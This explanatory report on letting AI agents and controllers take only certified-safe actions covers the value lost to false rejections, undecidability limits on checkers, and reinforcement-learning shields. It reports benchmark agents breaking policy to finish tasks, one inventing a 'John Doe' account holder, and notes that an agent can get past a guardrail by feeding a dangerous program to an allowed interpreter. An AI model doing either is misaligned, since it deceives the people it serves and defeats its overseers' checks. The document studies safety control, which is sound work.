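# What useful behavior is lost when AI systems may take only provably safe actions

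## What it means to allow only certified actions, and how to measure the loss

Under certificate-only acceptance, a machine or program that nobody fully trusts may take an action only if a small trusted program has checked evidence that the action is safe. Operating systems apply a form of this rule to programs submitted to run inside the system's core. Engineers apply it to aircraft and robots whose main controller is too complicated to verify. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed proofs of safety as the basis for advanced AI systems in general. By 2026, several designs had applied the rule to language-model agents, which are programs that use a language model to book, pay, write and delete on someone's behalf.

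The rule is appealing because its guarantee holds even if the system under control is clever, opaque or hostile. But it also blocks safe actions whenever no one can produce evidence that they are safe. Measuring this loss takes some care because it is easy to confuse with the value given up by avoiding real danger.

### One agent, one checker, one action

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a family that hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange three hotel nights and a visa. The agent acts through tool calls, requests to run an outside operation such as a booking or a payment. Before it starts, the two sides sign a contract in a formal language. The contract says that total commitments must stay within 2,000 euros, including fees, that every booked hotel must have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, and that the passport may go only to the designated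 consulate.

To book the Hotel Aurora for 900 euros, the agent submits the tool call with a proof that every clause of the contract will hold throughout the call. The checker itself forms the statement to be proved, using the contract, a description of what each tool can do and the records the agent can see, and then checks the proof. Aurora has a rating of 8 and none of the budget has been spent, so the booking runs. Earlier in the session, the agent had tried to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission and had no rating yet. The statement for that booking was false, so no proof could succeed and the call did not run. The agent received the reason as an error message and could then repair the proof, change the call or drop the plan.

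The three researchers wrote the session as an illustration; it is not a trial. In it, the untrusted side must find a proof, which is hard, and the trusted side only has to check it, which is easy. The checker did not need to detect the commission. The idea goes back to proof-carrying code, in which a program arrives with a proof of its own safety.

The contract's clauses are the *safety specification*, the precise statement of what must never happen or must always hold. The description of the tools is a small *world model*, the mathematical description of the environment that the agent uses to prove safety. The agent's proof is a *certificate*, finite evidence that an action meets the specification. A small trusted program, the *checker*, accepts or refuses the certificate. The checker always stops, but the search for a certificate might not, as Pérez-Acle (2026) notes in *No finite rulebook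 can certify every safe program*.

Which actions can be certified depends heavily on the world model. In the travel contract, the amount of a booking caps all charges. If it did not, a last booking that brought the total to 1,990 euros would be impossible to certify, even on a day when the hotel would add only 5 euros, because the proof has to cover every fee the model allows. Refusing that booking would be a *false rejection*, the refusal of an action that is in fact safe.

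Belvedere is a less clear case. It is an excellent hotel, but it fails the contract because nobody has rated it. Rejecting it is correct under the contract, yet the family may well see that as a loss. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss deliberately conservative specifications, which are sufficient for safety but not necessary for it. Anyone who counts false rejections has to say whether "safe" means meeting the specification or being harmless to the people concerned.

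A checker is *sound* if it never accepts an unsafe action and *complete* if it accepts every safe one. Either property is easy to get alone, since a checker that refuses everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on software that supervises agents, therefore calls for reporting wrong acceptances and wrong refusals together. No checker can have both properties for programs in a general-purpose language, because some questions about what such programs will do are undecidable. Designers who want a guarantee therefore keep soundness and give up some completeness.

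Sound checkers differ in how many safe actions they refuse. A checker is *permissive* if it allows many of the safe actions, and one sound checker is more permissive than another if it allows everything the other allows plus some other safe actions. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) proves a similar relation between two methods of supervising a controller. The second method leaves the controller alone in every state where the first does, and may do so in other states too. Many pairs of checkers can't be ranked this way, because each allows something the other refuses. Comparing them requires a measure of what the actions are worth.

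### Separating the cost of safety from the cost of certification

Let U be the set of everything the system could do, S the safe part of U, and C the certified part of S. Write V(U), V(S) and V(C) for the best value the system can achieve when it chooses only from that set. The value may be reward, money, finished tasks or time saved. Two differences then separate the losses:

- cost of safety = V(U) − V(S)
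- cost of certification = V(S) − V(C)

If the checker is sound, C lies inside S, which lies inside U, so neither loss can be negative. An unsound checker lets unsafe actions into C, and the "certified" system can then appear to outperform the best safe one.

Suppose a delivery robot can take three routes. The first takes 10 minutes but endangers people. The second takes 12 minutes and is safe, but there is no proof of this because the route passes through a crowd that the robot's world model cannot represent. The third takes 20 minutes and is certified safe. If each minute of travel counts as −1, V(U) is −10, V(S) is −12 and V(C) is −20. Requiring safety therefore adds 2 minutes, and requiring certification adds another 8.

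The certified robot's deliveries take twice as long as the unrestricted robot's, and safety accounts for two of the ten extra minutes. Comparing only these two robots could lead someone to attribute all ten to safety. A better model of crowds, a stronger prover or a person watching the crossing could save some or all of the other eight minutes. Saving the two minutes due to safety would require accepting the danger or finding a new route.

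Counting refusals would not have shown how much was lost. The checker refused one of two safe routes, so its false-rejection rate was 50%. If the certified route had taken 12.5 minutes, the rate would have been the same, but the delay would have been half a minute. If no route had been certified, the parcel would have stayed in the depot.

Pérez-Acle enumerated every machine of a simple type with three, four and five internal states and applied the crudest sound list, which admits a machine only if the forbidden operation appears nowhere in it. The list admitted 71.9% of the safe three-state machines and 47.3% of the safe five-state ones. An exact test exists for machines this small, so the whole loss comes from the crudeness of the list. But he also argues that a gatekeeper need not admit every safe program, so the count alone is not enough to measure the loss. The gatekeeper must admit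 a required set of programs and refuse the forbidden ones, and the rest are optional. Certification loses no value whenever C contains an action as good as the best in S, however many other safe actions the checker refuses.

### Costs that the sets leave out

Certification also takes time and computation, mostly to find the proof. A robot that spends three minutes proving its 20-minute route safe delivers after 23 minutes. Checking a certificate can be very quick. *CAGE* (2026), a scheme for authorizing agents' tool calls, reports less than a microsecond per decision for exact certificates and roughly 8 to 46 milliseconds for two more elaborate kinds.

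Designs that replace the proof checker with a second check by a language model have a different drawback, which is that they process more text. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, found that adding planning and verification steps to an agent multiplied the tokens (units of text) processed per task by 2.0 to 2.8. Such figures are scarce. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, compared six systems that enforce rules on agents and found no measurement of overhead for five of them.

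The other hidden loss is the task that an agent abandons after a refusal. *SafeCommit* (2026) lets a refused agent gather more evidence through a harmless probe, such as a dry run or a permissions check, and otherwise has it wait, ask for outside approval or abstain. But agents may not use such options well. Sah and colleagues found that after an intervention, agents completed the task at rates from nearly zero to about 21%.

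The same agents succeeded in 21.3% of episodes with no refusals or technical errors, compared with 18.7% of episodes with refusals alone. The two small models in the study failed mostly for reasons other than refusals. Success fell steeply, to 7.7%, only when refusals and technical errors occurred together.

False rejections can reduce safety as well as usefulness. *Parallax* (2026), which proposes a safety layer for agents, warns that users will be tempted to switch the layer off if it keeps blocking their legitimate work, just as users switched off overzealous antivirus software.

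### How refusals compound over a task

Even a low false-rejection rate per action can block most long tasks. Suppose a checker falsely rejects 2% of the actions a task needs, the rejections are independent, and a rejected action has no alternative. A task of n steps then passes the checker with probability 0.98ⁿ, which is 67% for 20 steps and 36% for 50. For 90% of 50-step tasks to pass, the false-rejection rate would have to fall to about 0.2% per action.

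The guarantee also weakens as the number of steps grows. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if a world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n.

The 36% estimate for 50-step tasks assumes that the agent never finds a substitute for a rejected action and that rejections are independent. If the agent finds an adequate substitute for half of the rejected actions, about 60% of these tasks can still be completed. Independence may not hold either, because checkers tend to fail on particular kinds of action. If all the rejections fell on one operation that few tasks use, only those tasks would fail, and they would fail every time.

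When a system can retry rejected steps, it may still complete the task but need more computation. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) analyzes agents whose every step must pass several fallible checks, with more checks per step as the task gets longer. Because these checks wrongly reject some steps, the number of model calls grows faster than the number of steps.

The simple formula can greatly overestimate the loss per task from the share of actions blocked. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) ran an agent through 949 episodes with and without a gate that blocked 78% of its calls. If every blocked call had been safe, necessary and irreplaceable, a five-step task would have got past the gate about once in 2,000 attempts. Task success actually fell from 25.4% to 18.0%, while the share of attacks on the agent that succeeded fell from 4.7% to 0.4%. The gate was a fallible language model, not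 a proof checker, and some of the calls it blocked deserved blocking.

Ray also proves that no study of an agent running without a gate can settle the question in general, because two agents can behave identically until the first refusal, after which one stops safely and the other proposes a new violation.

### What to measure, and against what

Researchers use four main kinds of measure: the false-rejection rate, the share of tasks completed, the reward a learning system collects, and the time and computation the work takes. All of them can mislead, and the false-rejection rate can do so in the most ways. One problem is that the rate depends on the unit counted. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), a language model asked to approve its own actions failed to execute 12.0% of harmless requests when the researchers counted single calls, but 3.3% when they grouped repeated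 calls into cases and took the majority decision.

Checking refusals against a reference set of rules can also miss wrong refusals if the reference contains the same mistake. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) turned the written policies of a simulated airline and a simulated shop into fixed rules and checked a customer-service agent's tool calls against them. When they replayed recorded airline conversations, the rules blocked 228 calls, and a separate hand-written rule set blocked all 228 too. But some of these refusals were wrong, because both rule sets blocked flight changes on basic-economy bookings even though the policy allows those passengers to upgrade their cabin. The mistake was found only when another language model judged a sample of the refusals against the full policy.

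Measuring task success avoids that problem but raises the harder one of choosing a baseline. The shop had 114 tasks, and each agent attempted every task four times. The unguarded agent succeeded in 239 of its 456 attempts (52.4%) and the guarded agent in 229 (50.2%), a difference within the noise. But 52 of the unguarded agent's successes broke the policy, compared with 11 of the guarded agent's. If only successes without a violation count, the rules raised the success rate from 41.0% to 47.8%.

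Even this result depends on the wording of one clause. If a customer's single "yes" covers a whole batch of announced changes rather than just one, the unguarded figure becomes 47.1% and the gain almost disappears.

*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls results like those 52 "corrupt success". They can make up the entire baseline. One model that Sah and colleagues tested without any verifier completed 22.7% of its airline tasks and committed a violation in every one it completed. In one of the shop tasks, a customer declined to give identifying details, and the agent got into an account by inventing a "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The benchmark scored this as a success. A checker that prevents such a result destroys no useful behavior, and the lost points belong under the cost of safety. Sah and colleagues address this with the safe success rate, which is the share of all tasks that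 the agent completed without a violation.

The gain in the shop is consistent with the accounting above. Narrowing a set of choices can never raise the best value in it, but V(S) describes the best possible safe behavior, and real agents fall short of that. Without a checker, an agent may take a forbidden shortcut even when a permitted path exists, and a refusal can push it back onto that path. Comparing results with and without a checker therefore mixes the loss from certification with the effects of the agent's own mistakes.

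Separating them requires a third run, with the same agent behind an ideal checker that always knows which actions are safe. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting the long-term memory of language-model agents, includes such a run. An agent built on the model Kimi-K2.5 scored 89.7 on the study's combined measure with the ideal checker and 50.3 with a small language model as the checker. The 39-point gap nearly measures the loss from certification, but the small model can also accept what it should refuse, which a sound checker never does.

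## Why no checker can approve every safe program

No checker of general-purpose programs can be both sound and complete because, as Alan Turing proved in 1936, no procedure can tell for every program whether it will eventually stop.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Suppose someone had such a procedure, D, which takes the text of a program and an input and always correctly outputs "stops" or "runs forever". A programmer could then use D to write a new program, G. G takes the text of a program and runs D to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. G loops forever if D outputs "stops", and stops at once if D outputs "runs forever". When G is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of whatever D outputs about it. This makes D wrong about G, which contradicts the assumption that D is always right, so no such procedure can exist.

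Confirming that a program stops is easier than confirming that it runs forever. If a program stops, we can confirm this by running it and waiting. Many programs that run forever are also easy to recognize, such as a loop with no exit, but no procedure can eventually confirm every program that runs forever. If one could, we could run it alongside the program, wait for whichever finished first, and have D after all.

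In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every property that depends only on what a program computes, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. Under Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has the property. To see why, suppose that a program that runs forever and produces nothing lacks the property. (If it has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.) Some other program, q, does have it. For any program M, one can write a new program that runs M silently and, if M stops, behaves like q. The new program has the property exactly when M stops, so a test for the property would solve the halting problem.

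The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text. It is easy to decide whether a certain instruction appears anywhere in the code, and many practical checkers depend on that.

### A program that is safe only if a puzzle has no solution

Pérez-Acle calls the forbidden operation "opening the safe". For any program M and input w, we can write a plan that simulates M on w without affecting the outside world and opens the safe if the simulation stops. The plan is safe exactly when M never stops on w.

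Suppose a checker were both sound and complete. Anyone could then find out whether M stops on w by running M on w while trying every possible certificate for the plan, one after another. If M stops, the run ends. If M never stops, the plan is safe, so some certificate works and the search finds it. Because the checker is sound, the search cannot succeed when M does stop. Either the run or the search therefore always finishes with the right answer, which would solve the halting problem. So no sound checker of programs is complete. The construction comes from a 2021 paper by Alfonseca and colleagues on whether people could contain a superintelligent machine.

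Pérez-Acle also gives a plan that nobody can currently prove safe or unsafe. It checks the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that no such number exists. The plan is short and readable, and it is safe if and only if the conjecture is true. Mathematicians have found no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so every feasible test run looks harmless.

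The conjecture was still open in September 2026, when OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved the weaker statement that every even number above 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors. 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026) describes the proof, which passed a computer check. A proof of the full conjecture would be a certificate for the Goldbach plan. A programmer could already write that plan into a checker as an approved exception, and the checker would be sound if the conjecture is true, but nobody could yet know that it was sound.

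### What finite evidence can settle

Pérez-Acle shows that, for a prohibition such as "never open the safe", a checker can confirm every violation but cannot always confirm compliance. A record of the run up to the moment the safe opens proves a violation, but while the safe stays closed, the next step might still open it.

Two other common kinds of rule are harder to check. One is confidentiality, here meaning that a program's published output must be the same whichever of two secrets it receives. Two outputs that agree so far may differ later. If one output is behind the other, an observer cannot tell whether that run has finished, which would reveal the secret, or is just slow. The other rule is that a program must eventually answer every request. Answering one request does not show that the program will answer the next, and no finite record distinguishes a request that will never be answered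 from one that will be answered late. For both rules, every sound checker fails to approve some compliant programs, and every sound detector of violations misses some violations.

A rule about visible behavior has a complete checker only if a finite record can establish compliance and nothing the program does afterwards can undo it. This condition underlies all the cases above. Pérez-Acle therefore suggests writing requirements in a form such as "publishes a signed attestation before acting". That makes compliance provable, but it may be the wrong thing to prove, because a program can publish its attestation and then open the safe.

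He also shows how to construct a safe program that a given checker misses. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety that the checker would accept, and opens the safe if it finds one. (A standard theorem guarantees that programs can refer to their own code.) If the checker accepted any such certificate, the program would find it and open the safe, so the checker would be unsound. A sound checker therefore accepts none, and the program searches forever without opening the safe. The program's length is roughly the checker's length plus a fixed amount, which was between 938 and 949 characters for four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters. Adding the missed program to the approved list creates a new checker, which misses another safe program.

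Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, apply similar arguments to language-model agents that write and run code. In their definition, a program that computes the same function as a dangerous program is also dangerous. They place a guardrail between the agent and the computer. By Rice's theorem, no guardrail can block every dangerous program while allowing every safe one. A finite blocklist cannot even block all the dangerous ones, because a program can be rewritten in infinitely many ways without changing what it computes. An allowlist that includes an interpreter can also be bypassed, since the agent can give the interpreter the dangerous program as data.

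Their title overstates the theorems, which only rule out recognizing every dangerous program in advance. A guardrail that refuses all code, or that intercepts the payment or deletion itself, works without recognizing dangerous programs.

Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor that watches a program and can only stop it can enforce only safety properties, whose violations happen at a definite moment. Such a monitor can't enforce "always answers eventually". In 2006, Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider compared monitors with analysis done before a program runs. According to Pérez-Acle's summary, the analysis can enforce exactly the decidable policies, while monitors can enforce only policies whose violations can be confirmed. "Never open the safe" is undecidable, but a monitor can enforce it by letting the Goldbach plan run and stepping in only if the plan reaches for the safe.

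### Time limits make the question answerable but slow

Real systems stop programs after a limited number of steps. With such a limit, T, it is always decidable whether a program opens the safe in time, because a checker can run it for T steps in a sealed environment and observe the result. Ideally, a pre-check would read the code and reach the same verdict faster.

For any pre-check, Pérez-Acle constructs a program that runs the pre-check on its own code and then does the opposite of the verdict. If the verdict is "permitted", the program performs the forbidden operation, opening a safe. If the verdict is "forbidden", it does nothing. Any verdict that arrives before the time limit runs out is therefore wrong, so in the worst case a pre-check that is always right must take about as long as running the program. He built such programs against eight pre-checks at eight time limits, from 8 to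 1,024 steps. The pre-check that simulated the program for the whole limit was right every time. The other seven, which included simulating for half the limit, searching the text for the forbidden operation and flipping a coin, were wrong every time.

This bound does not apply to a checker that may refuse programs it cannot decide, which is how practical checkers are fast. It also does not settle whether short, quickly checkable certificates could exist for every safe and every unsafe program under a time limit, which remains an open question in complexity theory.

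Franco and Gershenson reach a similar conclusion for agents with a limited context, limited values and tools that always stop. Safety is decidable for these agents, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. A verifier that can only observe the agent's responses may have to try every possible context. If a context has just ten entries with ten possible values each, there are ten billion contexts to try.

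### How often the obstruction appears

These results all concern the worst case. To see what happens with ordinary programs, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random ones for a simple machine, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6% were unsafe, and test runs usually caught those quickly. Among the longest programs, an 8-step run missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, a 16-step run missed 2.9%, and a 32-step run missed 0.2%. Across programs of all lengths, a 64-step run missed only two unsafe ones, and runs of 128 steps or more missed none.

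The confidentiality test wrongly refused between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on program length, no matter how long the test ran. In the cases examined in detail, the program published the same endless sequence for both secrets but at different speeds, so one output was always ahead of the other when the test stopped.

These figures come from a test that runs a program for a while and then guesses, so it is not a sound checker. His exhaustive run of all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions is a better guide to false rejections. In that run, sound methods settled safety for 98.2% of the programs, but settled confidentiality for only 42.6% of those with a known answer. Both experiments somewhat overstate how well checkers perform. The programs are tiny, nobody wrote them for a purpose, and the error rates for the random programs exclude any whose true status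 he could not establish, which are the most likely to be misjudged. Still, the results support his conclusion that the obstruction is adversarial, not typical. Someone can always write an uncertifiable program on purpose, but when a random program commits a violation, it usually does so early in its run.

### A list that contains everything required

Pérez-Acle also works out when a checker can admit every required program and nothing unsafe. Let O be the set of required programs, P the set of safe programs and A the set the checker admits. The goal is O ⊆ A ⊆ P. He proves that a checker that always reaches a verdict can achieve this exactly when some decidable set lies between O and P. If the checker may never reach a verdict on some programs, A only needs to be a set whose members a procedure can eventually confirm.

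In his deliberately simple example, the required programs are those that load a number and return it. There are infinitely many of them, all safe and easy to recognize from their text. The Linux kernel's verifier for small extension programs applies the same principle at a useful scale, admitting only programs it can prove safe and rejecting some safe ones. The theorem fails to help only when the requirements are too broad. If O contains every safe program, for example, no suitable list exists. But the theorem does not specify which programs belong in O, and the value lost to certification depends on that choice.

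### Whether any useful behavior disappears

When an agent that writes its own programs cannot get one certified, it can look for a certifiable substitute. Finding one is easy for the programs in the proofs above, because a program that does nothing can replace them both. The plan "solve this puzzle, then open the safe" never does anything visible if it is safe, and neither does the program that searches for its own certificate.

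When a rule simply prohibits an action, such as opening a safe, a checker may reject infinitely many safe programs without any loss of useful behavior. In any program that never opens the safe, each instruction to open it can be replaced with an instruction to stop. The original never reaches those instructions, so the new version behaves identically, and a checker can approve it just by reading the text. The replacement changes what the program does only if the original was unsafe, in which case the program stops partway through its work.

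The rule "always answers eventually" does not allow this trick, and some behavior is lost under it. A procedure can list all the certified programs, and each of them answers every request. We can then define a function that, on input i, runs the i-th certified program on i and adds one to the result. This function always gives an answer, but it differs from every certified program on at least one input, so no certified program computes it. Harper (2014), in *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems*, points to a more natural example. If every program in a programming language stops, an interpreter for that language cannot be written in it.

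Even when a certified program exists, it may be impractically long. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that for any language whose programs all stop, and any rate of growth, some function's shortest program in that language is longer than its shortest program in a general-purpose language by at least that much. The idea is to repeat the last paragraph's construction with a size limit. Suppose we list every program of up to 10¹⁰⁰ characters in the restricted language, then define a function that differs from each of them on one input and returns 0 once the list runs out. The restricted language can still express this function as a table, since only finitely many entries differ from 0. But no program on the list computes it, so the table needs more than 10¹⁰⁰ characters. In a general-purpose language, an interpreter for the restricted language and a few extra lines are enough.

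*Tradeoffs in Metaprogramming* has a simpler example of the same effect. A program that adds one to any number below 10¹⁰⁰ takes one line in an ordinary language, but the same program written as a lookup table would not fit in the observable universe.

Blum's theorem guarantees that bad cases exist, but Harper concedes that they might never arise in practice. There is good reason to expect them to be rare in useful work. Suppose a program always finishes within some time limit, and the restricted language can express that limit briefly and simulate another program while counting down. Then the program has a short equivalent in the restricted language, which simulates the original and stops when the count reaches zero. Many restricted languages can do this, including ones for the primitive recursive functions, which Meyer and Ritchie (1967) studied because the complexity of such a function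 is apparent from its program. In such languages, the enormous gaps can arise only for functions that take longer to compute than any limit the language can briefly express, which is longer than anyone would wait for a result.

The restriction still makes programs slower and harder to write. Harper gives the example of finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which an ordinary program does by repeatedly subtracting the smaller from the larger. In a language where every loop must count down by one, the code is painful to write. Libraries can hide the awkwardness, but the counter still slows the program down.

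Keeping the proof of termination beside the program, instead of building it into the code, can also reduce that overhead. *Auto formalisation of Chaitin and of the surprise incompleteness Theorem* (2026) notes that a program with such an external proof can be arbitrarily many times shorter than one that must certify its own halting. The running program then stays short and fast. But someone has to find the proof and send it to the checker, and Blum's theorem applies to the program and proof together, so in the bad cases the proof becomes enormous.

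An agent that writes new code and can put a check before each forbidden instruction therefore loses little useful behavior to undecidability alone. An agent that has to run other people's software is more limited, because somebody must rewrite that software or prove it safe as it stands. Adding checks also works only when the harm is an instruction that a checker can find. A car's program contains no instruction to collide, and the action that makes a collision unavoidable may come several seconds before it.

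## Shields in reinforcement learning

To prevent a collision, a checker has to work backwards from it to the last moment when braking would still have helped. Researchers in reinforcement learning have a standard way to do this, called shielding, and have measured how much useful behavior is lost with it.

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a reward. Over many attempts, or episodes, it adjusts its *policy*, its rule for choosing actions, to increase its total reward. Researchers usually model the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which lists the states and actions and gives the probability that each action leads from one state to another.

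An agent that learns by trial and error may crash many times before it learns not to. A *shield*, which control engineers call a safety filter, sits between the agent and the environment and removes or replaces actions that could lead to failure. Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shields to reinforcement learning in 2018, building on earlier methods for enforcing rules on software controllers.

### Working backwards from failure

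To compute a shield, an engineer needs a set of failure states and a world model that lists which states can follow each action. A program then takes these steps:

1. Mark the failure states and remove them.
2. Remove every state in which each available action could lead to a state already removed.
3. Repeat step 2 until a pass removes nothing.
4. In each remaining state, allow only the actions that are certain to lead to another remaining state.

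The states that remain form the *largest controlled-invariant set*. From any state in this set, some action is sure to keep the agent inside the set, while no policy can avoid failure with certainty from a state outside it. The checker uses the set as evidence that an action is safe, and only has to look up whether every possible next state belongs to it.

Suppose a car is driving towards a wall. Its state is its speed, v, and the number of free cells ahead. In each step the car moves v cells, and the driver then raises or lowers the speed by one or leaves it unchanged. The car fails if it hits the wall.

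The first pass removes every state in which the car has fewer free cells than its speed, because the next move hits the wall whatever the driver does. At speed 3, the car therefore needs at least 3 cells. The second pass raises this minimum to 5, because with 4 cells the car would move 3 and then be at speed 2 with 1 cell left, a state the first pass removed. The third pass raises it to 6, and later passes leave it there, because 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 cells are enough to stop. In general, a car at speed v needs v + (v − 1) + … + 1 = v(v + 1)/2 cells.

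At speed 2 with 8 free cells, the shield lets the driver speed up, since the car will then be at speed 3 with 6 cells left. With 7 free cells, it blocks the same action.

Suppose the road may be wet, and the engineer can guarantee only that braking reduces speed by one unit every two steps. The car then spends two steps at each speed and needs v(v + 1) cells to stop. With 6 cells left, the first shield allows speed 3, while a shield based on this weaker guarantee allows only 2. With 100 cells left, the limits are 13 and 9. Over long distances, halving the guaranteed braking lowers the permitted speed by about 29%.

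This slowdown is necessary for safety if the road can be wet. If the road is always dry but nobody can prove it, speed 3 with 6 cells left is safe, and blocking it is a false rejection.

Relative to its world model, a shield of this kind is sound, meaning it makes every agent safe, and complete, meaning it never interferes with an agent that is already safe. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) traces both properties to Alshiekh and colleagues. These properties do not conflict with the undecidability results for programs, because the model has finitely many states and the procedure can examine them all.

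### When the cost of certification is zero

Several researchers have reported that shields hinder learning or limit the reward an agent can reach. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, October 2025) proves that this need not happen when the filter is *perfect*, also called least restrictive. A perfect filter replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action unchanged. An action counts as safe if it is certain to keep the system in the largest controlled-invariant set.

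The theorem has three parts. An agent that starts in the safe set and trains under a perfect filter never leaves that set. A learning algorithm that converges in ordinary environments also converges under the filter if its usual conditions, such as sufficient exploration, still hold. And if a policy's reward under the filter is within ε of the best possible, then running the policy with the same filter earns a reward within ε of the best safe policy's.

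The third part rests on a short argument. Let φ(s, a) be the action that the filter executes when the agent proposes a in state s. Let r be the reward, V the value of a state, and γ a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The best value under the filter comes from maximizing

r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ · E[V(next state)]

over all proposals a. But the executed actions φ(s, a) are exactly the safe ones, since the filter never executes an unsafe action and passes every safe one. The agent therefore faces the same problem as one that maximizes r(s, a) + γ · E[V(next state)] over safe actions only. The two problems lead to the same equation for V, and that equation has a single solution.

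The certified set C equals the safe set S, so V(S) − V(C) = 0 and requiring certification loses no value beyond what is lost by requiring safety. The theorem does not apply to V(U) − V(S), the value lost by restricting the system from the unrestricted set U to safe actions. For example, a perfectly shielded car would still have to go around a wall even if driving through it were the quickest way to the destination.

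The theorem also does not help when the shield is stricter than necessary. If the road is dry, a car that trains under the wet-road shield will converge to the best policy that shield permits, so it will keep driving more slowly than it needs to. The theorem describes the limit of unlimited training in an unchanging environment, and it gives no rate of convergence.

Training with the filter matters too. Oh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which controllers that did not account for their filter kept proposing unsafe actions. The filter repeatedly overrode them, so the machine switched back and forth between the controller's actions and the filter's.

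### Two driving tasks

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated robot problems. In the first, a two-wheeled car drives to a goal inside a walled square and must avoid four pillars. In the second, it follows a circle as fast as it can without crossing the walls. They ran each method five times with different random seeds.

They compared two filters, both using a fallback controller they had trained beforehand. The value-based filter relies on a neural network's estimate of whether the current state is safe. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback controller, and accepts the action only if the simulated car stops without a violation.

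One baseline was soft actor-critic, a common learning algorithm, run without a filter but with each episode ending at the first violation. The other was constrained policy optimization, which is designed to keep the average number of violations within a set limit.

The rollout-based filter had no violations in either task. The value-based filter had some, though fewer than either baseline. In the goal task, both filtered agents earned about as much reward as the unfiltered soft actor-critic agent. Constrained policy optimization earned much less after the same amount of training, but caught up when the researchers trained it longer.

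In the circle task, the agent with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and ended with clearly more reward than all the others. The researchers suggest that an unfiltered agent often crashes into the wall when it tries to go fast along the circle. The filter prevents those crashes, so the agent spends more of its training on useful driving.

These results fit the theorem but do not test it directly, because neither filter was perfect. Exact methods for computing the largest safe set work only for up to about six continuous dimensions, but the car's observations had 40 in the circle task and 72 in the goal task. The researchers also did not know the best safe reward, so they could not measure how far the filtered agents fell short of it.

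The violation counts cover only the task policy's training, which took 100,000 steps in one task and 150,000 in the other. Before that, the researchers had trained the fallback controller for two million steps in simulation. A team without a good simulator would have to train the fallback controller on the real machine, and its mistakes during training would happen there.

The rollout-based filter's guarantee also holds only if stopping is safe. Stopping is safe for a small robot on an empty floor, but fallback controllers in aircraft and road vehicles often need another safe way to end a maneuver.

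### Allowing a small risk

The backward procedure treats a one-in-a-million chance of failure like a certainty. If the car's model includes a tiny chance, at every step, that the brakes do nothing, then from any moving state the brakes could fail repeatedly until the car hits the wall. The procedure therefore removes every moving state and certifies only staying parked.

Probabilistic shields avoid this by permitting some risk. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) defines the risk of an action as the probability of eventual failure if the agent takes it and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield allows every action whose risk is at most a chosen threshold. If no action qualifies, it allows the least risky ones.

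A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. Before the choice, it gives the agent a list of allowed actions, so the learning algorithm must be able to use such a list. After the choice, it replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. This works with any algorithm but can distort learning, because the agent may receive a reward for an action it did not choose.

Pranger and Könighofer tested shields in two small grid worlds, with five runs for each setting. In one, the agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava, and the thresholds were 1% and 0.1%. The shielded agents earned high rewards early and rarely fell into the lava. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell in throughout training.

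In the other world, an adversary patrolled the route to the goal. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded one kept getting caught and its reward stayed low. The shield made the agent more useful because the agent did not have to learn how to evade the adversary. The method computes the risk of every action in every state explicitly, so for now it works only for small state spaces.

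Small risks compound over many steps, just as small false-rejection rates do, so a threshold on each action does not limit the risk of a whole task. An agent that takes 50 shortcuts, each with a permitted 1% chance of a crash, has about a 39% chance of crashing.

Heck and colleagues therefore set the limit on the total probability of failure. They prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, in some environments no shield can enforce the limit without interfering with some agent that already respects it. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot down the left or the right road, each road has a shortcut with a 20% chance of a crash, and the overall limit is 10%. An agent that would take only one of the shortcuts, whether left or right, has a 10% chance of crashing, while an agent that would take both has a 20% chance.

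When the robot takes the left road, the shield cannot determine what the robot would have done on the right. Allowing both shortcuts lets some agents exceed the limit, and blocking either one interferes with an agent that was within it. So even a perfect world model cannot make this kind of shield both sound and complete.

A designer who knows that the left shortcut is the valuable one can preserve some reward by allowing it and blocking the other. But that shield has to be designed for the task, whereas a perfect zero-risk filter can be used for every task in the same environment.

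A shield that keeps a memory of the agent's past actions can allow more behavior than one that doesn't. Suppose an agent passes two junctions in a row, each with a shortcut that carries a 10% chance of a crash, and the total crash risk may not exceed 10%. Taking one shortcut is acceptable, but taking both brings the risk to 19%. A shield without memory has to block one of the shortcuts permanently, while a shield with memory can block the second only if the agent has used the first.

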